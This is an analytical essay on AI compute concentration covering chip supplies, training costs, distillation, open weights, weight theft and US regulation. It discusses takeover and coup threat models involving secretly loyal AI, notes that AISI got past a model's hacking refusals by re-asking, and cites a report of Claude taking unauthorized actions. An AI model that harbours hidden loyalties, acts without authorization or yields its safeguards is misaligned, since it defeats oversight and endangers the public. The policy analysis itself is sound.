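| Compute that has ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made chips | About 10% |
| Compute that Chinese companies can use, including smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad | About 14% |
| AI chips by number, regardless of how powerful they are | About 18% |

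ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the third figure, which it estimates at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). About 1 million of these are in data centres outside China that Chinese companies use remotely, many of them in Southeast Asia. Chinese manufacturers made another 900,000. The rest are foreign chips, about half of them bought legally and half smuggled. The total is larger than OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, but many Chinese companies share it.

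Smuggling is the hardest part to measure. ChinaTalk estimates that about 450,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If those chips provide as much computing power per megawatt as OpenAI's, that is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which would put the true number towards the top of Epoch AI's range.

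H100-equivalents also understate China's ability to run models. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. These chips count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but they have fast memory. ChinaTalk considers each one arguably better than an H100 for running models, though much less useful for training them.

China's own chipmakers are still far behind. Huawei, the largest, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and its big data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. American policy could narrow or widen the gap. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), US officials approved licences to export more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but US records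 list the chips as not shipped.

All other countries together have received about 18% of the compute produced since 2022. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have around 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026, about as much as OpenAI alone was using a year earlier. European companies control only part of this capacity, because American cloud companies own some of the data centres and customers anywhere can rent them.

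## Who could build such a system?

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a system that could take over. The largest training runs so far are the best guide, because a more capable system will probably need at least as much compute unless somebody finds much better methods. The largest run that outsiders have been able to estimate produced Grok 4, which Musk's xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate is uncertain because it relies largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. Some later models have probably used more.

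### What one large training run costs

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. With 100,000 H100s running at 40% of that speed, a run the size of Grok 4's would take:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

At $2 per chip per hour, renting the chips would cost about $700 million. A builder with only 1,000 chips would pay the same total but need 40 years to finish the run. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that SpaceX's data centre of that name had the computing power of 1.1 million H100s in August 2026, enough to finish the run in 13 days.

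The cost depends on utilisation and the rental price. At 20% utilisation, the run would take 290 days and cost $1.4 billion. At 40% utilisation and a rental price of $3 an hour, it would cost about $1 billion. Buying the chips would cost more. According to Pilz and colleagues, the 200,000 chips in the original Colossus cost about $7 billion, so 100,000 would cost about $3.5 billion, and they would need about 150 megawatts of power.

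The compute behind leading language models has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs keep growing at that rate, they will be ten times as large in about 17 months. A run ten times the size of Grok 4's would cost $7 billion at the same rental price and take four years on 100,000 chips.

### Most of the money goes on experiments

Before the final training run that produces a released model, developers test ideas in smaller runs, generate training data and train models that nobody outside the company sees. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, considers such experiments essential before committing to a long and costly run.

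In March 2026, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compared the two kinds of spending at three companies. OpenAI's figures are estimates, while MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research spending when they sold shares to the public:

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
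| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

If the final training run takes between 10% and 23% of the research budget, a $700 million run implies a budget of roughly $3 billion to $7 billion. OpenAI's research budget has since grown beyond that range, to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

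The shares are rough estimates of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the company's video models, the share falls to about 12%.

A company that follows the leader can skip many experiments by reading papers, hearing rumours, studying how the leader's model behaves or training on its outputs. Just knowing that an approach works saves money, because the follower can put all its effort into it. If following saved a great deal, followers would spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs than the leader does. MiniMax seems to, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion from.

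### The possible builders

The table shows how long each builder would need for a training run the size of Grok 4's if it used all its compute, again at 40% utilisation. The first six rows use the estimates for the end of 2025.

| Builder | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 8 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 9 days |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 12 days |
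| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 15 days |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 24 days |
| All Chinese companies together | 2,800,000 | 5 days |
| Reflection AI, with the chips from one rental contract | about 100,000 | 5 months |
| A university or small company | 1,000 | 40 years |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best placed to build such a system. They have the compute and the researchers, and their best models are within a few months of one another. But OpenAI and Anthropic depend on data centers owned by other companies, and those companies could refuse to host a training run they thought was too dangerous.

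Other American companies have plenty of chips but weaker models. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 with about an eighth of the compute, according to Epoch AI's speculative estimates for both models. Amazon, one of the biggest investors in data centres, released its Ergo model in December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that a closed model had reached Ergo's score 175 days earlier. Meta is closer to the leading companies. Its Muse Spark scored 155 in April 2026, when OpenAI's best model scored 158.

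These companies need better research more than they need chips, and they can try to hire the people who do it. The hardware will be ready if they succeed. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027, or about nine the size of Grok 4's.

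Chinese developers, by contrast, have strong researchers but few chips per company. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Chinese models have been 4 to 14 months behind American ones since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap may be widening. If Chinese companies pooled the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in the table, they would have more than enough to build such a system, but pooling them would probably take a government order.

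Governments have money and legal powers but few suitable computers of their own. Pilz and colleagues found that even Britain, Germany and Japan, once strong in supercomputing, now play only a marginal part. A government could pay or compel companies on its territory to build the system, but outside the United States and China there are few large sites to take over.

Several newer companies have famous founders and a lot of money but have had little time to build anything. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, has collected what they have disclosed about their compute. Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion and uses Google's chips. Four well-known Google researchers, including Jeff Dean, started Discovery Loop in August 2026 with Google as an investor. Thinking Machines has agreed with Nvidia to install at least a gigawatt of chips, though much of that may not be running before 2029.

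Reflection AI agreed in June 2026 to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for compute. At $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, that would rent about 100,000 of them. A start-up can therefore already rent enough compute to match the largest known training run in five months. But the run would leave no compute for experiments or customers, and by the time it finished, the leading developers would have moved on to larger runs.

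Universities, small companies, criminal groups and private individuals can't train a leading model from scratch. They could cause an AI catastrophe only if training gets much cheaper or they obtain a model somebody else has trained.

More builders will pass any fixed computing threshold over time. The first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. If trends continue, there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Many will come from the same few companies, but some start-ups can already afford a training run of that size, which costs about $140 million on the assumptions above.

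### Cheaper training

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, estimated in a podcast interview, AXRP's *37* (2024), that they reduce it roughly threefold a year. At that rate, the cost of matching Grok 4 would fall from $700 million to about $230 million after one year, $26 million after three and $3 million after five.

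Sevilla's example was GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The researcher Andrej Karpathy guessed that it originally cost around $100,000 to train, and in 2024 he trained an equivalent for about $700. The cost therefore fell about 2.7-fold a year, though cheaper chips probably account for some of that.

The builder with 1,000 chips would therefore finish sooner by waiting for better methods than by starting a 40-year run today. If methods improve threefold a year, the fastest plan is to wait almost three and a half years and then train for 11 months. The builder would match Grok 4 after about four years and four months without buying another chip.

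Moonshot, a Chinese developer, did far better than that. Its Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, slightly above Grok 4, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about one eighty-sixth as much as Grok 4. On the assumptions above, that run would cost $8 million and take 1,000 chips less than six months.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, which explains part of the difference. But Kimi K2.5 also used only about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute and scored just two points lower. The price of Kimi K2.5's experiments is unknown, but half a year after the most expensive known training run, a company with modest resources could afford the final run for a model about as good.

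Better algorithms do much less to help a small builder take the lead, because the leaders use them too. Some also save proportionally more compute in large runs than in small ones. *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that OpenAI and Google, which have a great deal of compute, made many of the most important discoveries, including reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer). A builder with few chips can benefit from such discoveries only once they spread.

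### Learning from the leader

Ideas spread quickly. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, although the figure for o1 is little more than a guess.

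Even a company behind the leader that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would use those months to improve. Leading companies also get ideas from others by reading published research and hiring from smaller competitors. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute.

Distilling the leader's model may save a follower more compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites evidence that about 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to a smaller model. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of querying Claude more than 13 million times, which may have given MiniMax 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

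How well a distilled model performs depends heavily on its size. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller models. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, R1 scored 79.8%, the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may do well on familiar tests but worse elsewhere, and they can't easily learn long, complex skills without practice of their own. The leader can also stop others from distilling its best model by keeping that model to itself.

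Experts disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, argues that it contributed relatively little to Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi calls the model "somewhat distilled" and suspects that it does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

American companies later strengthened their defences against distillation, and three US security agencies took action. Chinese developers then released no major model for about two months, which some observers took as proof that they had depended on distillation. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked fourth in the world on Artificial Analysis' index. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) considers this the clearest counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. The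 release does refute that claim, but it doesn't show how much distillation helped, because Moonshot could have collected American models' outputs before the defences improved.

### Models that anyone can download

If a developer publishes its model's weights, others can use the model without training their own. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones therefore roughly indicates how long a dangerous ability stays with a few companies.

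The four-month lag that Epoch AI found for early 2026 was slightly longer than the three-month average between 2023 and October 2025. To measure the lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open-weight models, and the average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's.

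Other measurements use different tests. AISI examined hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a similar comparison from October 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined several abilities, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Raschka counted the days since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a general index.

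| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | The best on each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, general ability, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, hacking, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

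A model can score well overall and still be weak in the abilities that matter most for a catastrophe. Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis' general index, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest leading models. Open-weight models may also trail closed ones by longer than public tests suggest, because they tend to do worse on private tests and because closed developers sometimes hold back their best models.

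On the other hand, an open-weight model may be more dangerous than a closed one of the same ability, because its developer can't monitor or ban its users, or withdraw the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. DeepSeek V4 Pro is also cheap. A long simulated attack cost AISI roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and would cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at its developer's prices, though that model didn't get as far. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

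Running the largest open-weight models takes a couple of servers, but even this obstacle is temporary. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the best models.

This route stays open only while some company near the front keeps publishing its weights. Meta and Alibaba have shown signs of moving towards closed models. Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, so the lag would roughly double to six months if Chinese developers stopped publishing. Models already published would remain available.

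### Rented chips and scattered data centres

Renting chips removes the need to build a data centre, but few cloud companies have 100,000 chips to spare. Bogaart and colleagues report that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year in 2026, while the capacity to produce it grew three- to fourfold.

A follower needs far less computing power. Renting a thousand chips at $2 an hour each costs $48,000 a day, an ordinary order for a large cloud company. Those chips could complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in under six months. Checking customers' identities might stop a known criminal group from renting them, but it wouldn't stop a legitimate but careless company.

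A builder could also combine chips at many sites. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to do this more often, because a single site may not get enough electricity. But splitting the work doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, and the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model. In a 2024 forecast, Epoch AI assumed that companies could bring together only 10% to 40% of the existing supply of power and chips for a training run split this way.

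Distance is a problem because the sites have to exchange so much data. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, an update takes two bytes for each of them, and the sites exchange updates after each of 100,000 training steps. Each exchange is then 2,000 gigabytes. Over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, one exchange would take about four and a half hours, and all of them would take 50 years. Over a private link a thousand times as fast, all of them would take less than three weeks.

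Companies that can afford such links can therefore connect their data centres, though SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its others. A scattered group of volunteers or criminals would need methods that exchange updates much less often. Exchanging them once every 100 steps would reduce the 50 years to about six months, but the model might learn less well. The group would also have to find the chips.

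### Stealing a finished model

A follower can get the leader's own model only by stealing it. Theft would save the follower the $700 million training run and the billions spent on experiments, and might even yield a model that the developer had not yet released. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1,000 gigabytes, which fit on a pocket-sized drive.

A developer can slow copying by limiting how much unexplained data leaves its data centre. If the limit were 10 gigabytes a day, for example, a thief working over the network would need 100 days to copy the whole model and would risk discovery every day. The limit wouldn't stop an employee who could connect a drive to the right machine.

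How much a thief could do with a stolen model depends on how many chips the thief has. A criminal group with 16 chips could run the model but couldn't improve it much. A government or a large company could run and improve it, so theft could put it at the front of AI development for a few months. Either kind of thief could easily remove the model's safeguards, because people who have a model's weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

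### Being first and following later

These routes become available at different times. The table shows who could probably have a system of a given ability, and how long after a leading developer first has one. It assumes that the lags measured so far will continue.

| Time since the leader's success | Who could have a system as capable |
|---|---|
| None | The leader, and anyone who steals the weights and has the chips to run them |
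| A few months | The other leading developers |
| 3 to 8 months | Anyone who can download an open-weight model and rent about 16 chips |
| About a year | Anyone with a powerful home computer |
| 4 years or more | A group that trains its own model on 1,000 chips |

Building the first such system takes billions of dollars, hundreds of thousands of chips and some of the world's best researchers. Perhaps five to ten organisations have all three or could soon get them. A year later, anyone with an internet connection and a good computer may be able to have the same ability. The concentration of computing power therefore limits who can be first far more than it limits who can follow.

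The danger from a late builder depends on the kind of catastrophe. To take over, a single system would have to defeat its rivals, and one that arrived eight months late would face better systems, so a late builder is unlikely to cause a takeover of this kind. Releasing an engineered virus doesn't require a lead. A system that could design one this year could still cause a catastrophe next year, even if the leading systems were much better by then, unless people had improved their defences.

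AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare. Four to seven months may be enough to repair widely used software, but not to fit air filters in most buildings. If one careless builder with such a system could cause a pandemic, limiting who can build one first would mainly delay the danger.

The lags could also grow. If a leader automated its research and kept its best models private, followers could not learn from those models' outputs and might fall years behind in ability. Being first would then be a much bigger advantage than it is today. Less capable systems would still keep spreading, though, and some of them might be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

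## Does concentrated computing power make the danger smaller or larger?

If only five to ten organisations can build the first system capable of a takeover, there are few places where a fatal mistake can happen. But whichever succeeds may gain great power over everyone else. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) divides the catastrophic risks into chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI. Concentrating compute should reduce the chaos but make it easier for a few people to gain too much power. Its effect on loss of control is harder to work out.

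### The case for fewer builders

Suppose that n developers build very capable systems, and each has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that one developer causes no catastrophe, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that none of them does. If p is 2%, the total grows quickly with the number of builders:

| Number of builders | Chance of catastrophe |
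|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |

Agreements are also easier to keep in a small group. Suppose that an agreement to slow down fails if any developer breaks it, and that each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping it. The agreement would hold 59% of the time with five developers and 0.5% of the time with fifty.

A few large sites are easier to inspect than many small ones. A data centre big enough to train a leading model uses so much power that its owner can hardly hide it from the electricity company. Having few developers may help too. In response to a proposal for a market of private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that with only about five leading laboratories, a government agency might assess them faster and more independently. It adds that a rule requiring tests before release is only as strong as the agency's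 capacity to carry them out. The number of very large models is rising fast, so the agency would have to grow quickly even if the number of companies stayed the same.

### Why the formula can mislead

The developers' risks are correlated, because they use similar methods and may all make the same mistake. Suppose that half of each developer's 2% risk comes from a cause that affects all of them at once. The total risk is then 5.9% with five developers and 40% with fifty. If the whole 2% came from a shared cause, the total risk would be 2% regardless of the number of developers.

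The formula also assumes that one failure is enough for catastrophe and that nobody else can stop it. If other systems can stop it, more builders may mean more defenders. The formula also uses the same p for early and late builders, although late builders may face much better defences.

The most doubtful assumption is that p stays the same when the number of builders changes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks careful developers can make the others more careful, in what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

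If Amodei is right, an extra builder can reduce the total risk. Suppose a sixth developer with a p of 1% joins the five, and its example lowers their p from 2% to 1.5%. The total falls from 9.6% to 8.2%. But if its arrival makes the others hurry and raises their p to 2.5%, the total rises to 12.8%. Amodei runs the company he is defending, and he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

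There is some evidence that competition makes developers less careful. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. A developer with no close rival would have less reason to do this, but it might become complacent or use its spare time to extend its lead. A lone builder would be as dangerous as the five together only if its p were 9.6%, almost five times as high as each of theirs. That is possible, but considering only accidents, the argument for fewer builders is fairly strong.

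### A company that nobody can check

The argument looks weaker if the builder might deliberately misuse its AI. Cotra argues on Planned Obsolescence that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. AI will look for software flaws, watch for fraud and run military defences. If one company pulls far ahead, the police and the army will depend on a supplier they cannot check.

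Cotra describes two ways the company could abuse this position. It could build AI that was secretly loyal to the company or its chief executive and sell it to the government, which would be like having double agents run the state. Or it could sell nothing and use its best models to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine such seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups*. In the past, anyone who wanted to overthrow a government needed soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and enough of them could refuse. AI could remove this protection in three ways:

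- A head of state or company could replace soldiers and staff with AI systems that obeyed only him.
- Somebody could train a secret loyalty into systems that the army and the government later adopted.
- A small group could keep for itself systems that were far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and designing weapons.

A secret loyalty could spread to later models if AI did most of the work of training them. Today, hundreds of researchers and engineers contribute to a leading model, and any of them might notice something odd. If AI systems replaced most of those people, perhaps only one person would need to know about the loyalty.

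Solving alignment would not prevent this, because a secretly loyal system would be doing what somebody intended. Better alignment techniques might even make such a system more reliable.

These scenarios need a much larger lead than any company has now, or armed forces that have already handed much of their work to AI. Companies also face restraints besides rival models. The police can enter their buildings, and employees can warn the public, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. If AI replaces employees, fewer people will be able to do this. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent computers from companies that could turn them off, though Google does not.

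The chance of a seizure of power can go into the formula. If s is the chance that a developer's leaders or some other small group use its systems to seize power, and this is independent of the accidents, the total is:

1 − (1 − p)^n × (1 − s)

The numbers below are invented and only show how the two dangers trade off:

| Builders | Chance of an accident at each (p) | Chance of a seizure of power (s) | Total |
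|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 2% | 1% | 10.5% |
| 5, in a closer race | 3% | 1% | 15.0% |
| 50 | 2% | 0% | 64% |

With these numbers, five builders are slightly safer than one, unless the race between them raises p from 2% to 3%. A lone builder would be safer if its s were below about 8.7%. Nobody has a good estimate of s, and history is little help because no group has had such tools before. The only clear conclusion comes from the last row, which shows that spreading the ability to build the most dangerous systems to fifty developers is a bad idea if a single failure is enough for catastrophe.

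### When outsiders cannot examine the systems

Concentration also creates a risk even if every developer means well, because a flaw in one widely used model affects all its users at once. Buying from several suppliers may not solve this. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that apparently competing models may run on the same cloud or on chips from the same manufacturer.

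Marciniak, a physicist at the University of Gdańsk, argues that large technology companies act as a form of private government. Their terms of service can determine what research outsiders may do, and their technical decisions can determine which programs work together. He considers this most dangerous when people need a service, cannot easily replace it, cannot see how the company makes decisions and have no effective way to appeal. He reviews other people's research and does not measure how much harm concentration causes.

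He also argues that researchers without industrial amounts of compute can study small models but may be unable to test companies' claims about the largest ones. This mixes two obstacles, lack of access and lack of chips. A good university department could afford to rent the chips needed to run a leading model, but if the model is closed, researchers need permission to examine its internals. Chips are the main obstacle when researchers want to repeat the training to find out why a model acquired a certain behavior.

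Companies often give universities free cloud credits, but researchers who depend on a company for their chips may hesitate to criticise it. Marciniak therefore wants public research capacity as well as stronger competition law. A public cluster of 1,000 chips would cost about $17.5 million a year at $2 per chip per hour. It could train a capable model but would be far too small to produce the first dangerous system. A cluster a hundred times as large would add another possible builder to the formula.

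### Laws that count operations

The best-known laws on leading models use training compute to decide which models they cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later refinement. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

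A compute threshold is easy to apply before anyone knows what a model can do, and it spares small companies the paperwork. But it is a poor measure of ability. Epoch AI's estimates put these three models on different sides of the thresholds, although their scores are almost the same:

| Model | Score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
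|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 147 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 150 | about 6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 148 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No |

The estimates are rough, but small errors could not explain the gap between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5. The European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold, so it could deal with a case like Kimi K2.5.

Algorithms also keep improving, so a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now may take only 10^25 in about two years. Fixed thresholds therefore work much better for regulating the first developer of a dangerous system than for regulating later ones. Lawmakers could keep lowering the thresholds, but that would impose the same duties on ever smaller companies, some of which might quit and leave the field to the largest ones.

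The state laws also leave out a gradual loss of human control to many AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk cover only deaths, injuries or damage from a "single incident". That wording suits an attack by one system, but a gradual loss of control may involve no incident to report.

### Three bills and a voluntary accord

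*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that were before the US Congress in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who examines the models | Main requirement | Limits on the pace of development |
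|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | None |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | None |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards before internal or external use | The regulator could limit how fast capabilities or the inputs to development grow |

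FRONTIER is the least likely to entrench the largest companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which based a developer's duties on its size. But FRONTIER's light rules would do less to restrain a careless leading company.

A licence such as MONITOR's would keep careless developers from releasing models. It could also protect large companies from competition, because they can more easily afford the lawyers and tests. A rule that applies only when a model is released does little about a company that keeps its best model to itself, which is the situation Cotra fears most.

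SAFE would address that situation by having evaluators test models before the developer uses them internally. They might notice that a model is misaligned, and also that a few executives have access to abilities that nobody else has. The draft would let the regulator require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. Its sponsors have also promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

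SAFE's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. Under Chan and colleagues' central numbers, a software-driven intelligence explosion could finish in about that time. Congress would first have to pass the bill, which has only one Republican sponsor.

All three bills would give the government more power over AI, which is a weakness if the government is the small group to worry about. A president who controlled the regulator could block every model except those of a friendly company. Published reasons for each decision, appeals to the courts and evaluators who could report to Congress would make this harder.

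On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on each model, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire auditors.

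Outside auditors could reduce both dangers if they had full access and did not fear losing the contract. An auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to soften its criticism. In September, California passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. These laws may help with competence, but they do not change who pays the auditors.

### Opening up or splitting up the leader

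Cotra doubts that keeping several companies at the same level is a good remedy for one company's dominance, because a close race leaves each company less time to make its systems safe and governments could hardly arrange such a tie. On Planned Obsolescence, she suggests two other measures.

Her first is to make companies sell outsiders any model they use internally. Rivals, journalists and government agencies would then have the same model as the company's own researchers. This would prevent the most extreme kind of exclusive access, but the company could still run far more copies than any customer.

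Such a rule could also spread dangerous abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Under Cotra's rule, it would have had to sell the model anyway or stop using it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models to selected partners first. A compromise would be to give the government, courts and approved researchers immediate access, and the public access later. This would let many independent people check the company without giving every paying customer a tool that can design viruses.

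Cotra's second measure is to make companies train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise. A model that obeyed the law would refuse to help with a coup, whoever asked. This safeguard would be less useful against a leader who first changed the law or packed the courts. It also depends on alignment working, since developers can't make a model law-abiding if they can't control what goals it acquires.

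A third party would have to verify both measures. An inspector cannot read a model's goals from its weights, so checking for secret loyalties would mean examining the training data, the instructions and the record of who changed them. This is much easier to do at one company with a few large training runs than at fifty small companies.

Competition authorities could instead break up a company that had become too powerful. But if they split a developer in two, both halves would start with the same model and the same goals. The two companies would race each other, while a flaw in their shared model could cause both to fail together. If p is 2%, the extra builder could raise the risk of accidents from 2% to 4% as their models diverged. Less drastic measures would preserve a choice of suppliers without deliberately creating new builders. For example, authorities could stop cloud companies from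 refusing to serve a rival or from reserving all their chips for one developer.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and its lead to a less careful rival. Developers could avoid this by slowing down together, but US competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks much like an agreement to limit production.

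On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems. Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the promise. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but announced no similar commitments, according to Lau and colleagues.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. They claim that the leaders' public statements formed an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their lawyer warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. The subscribers do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for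 regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

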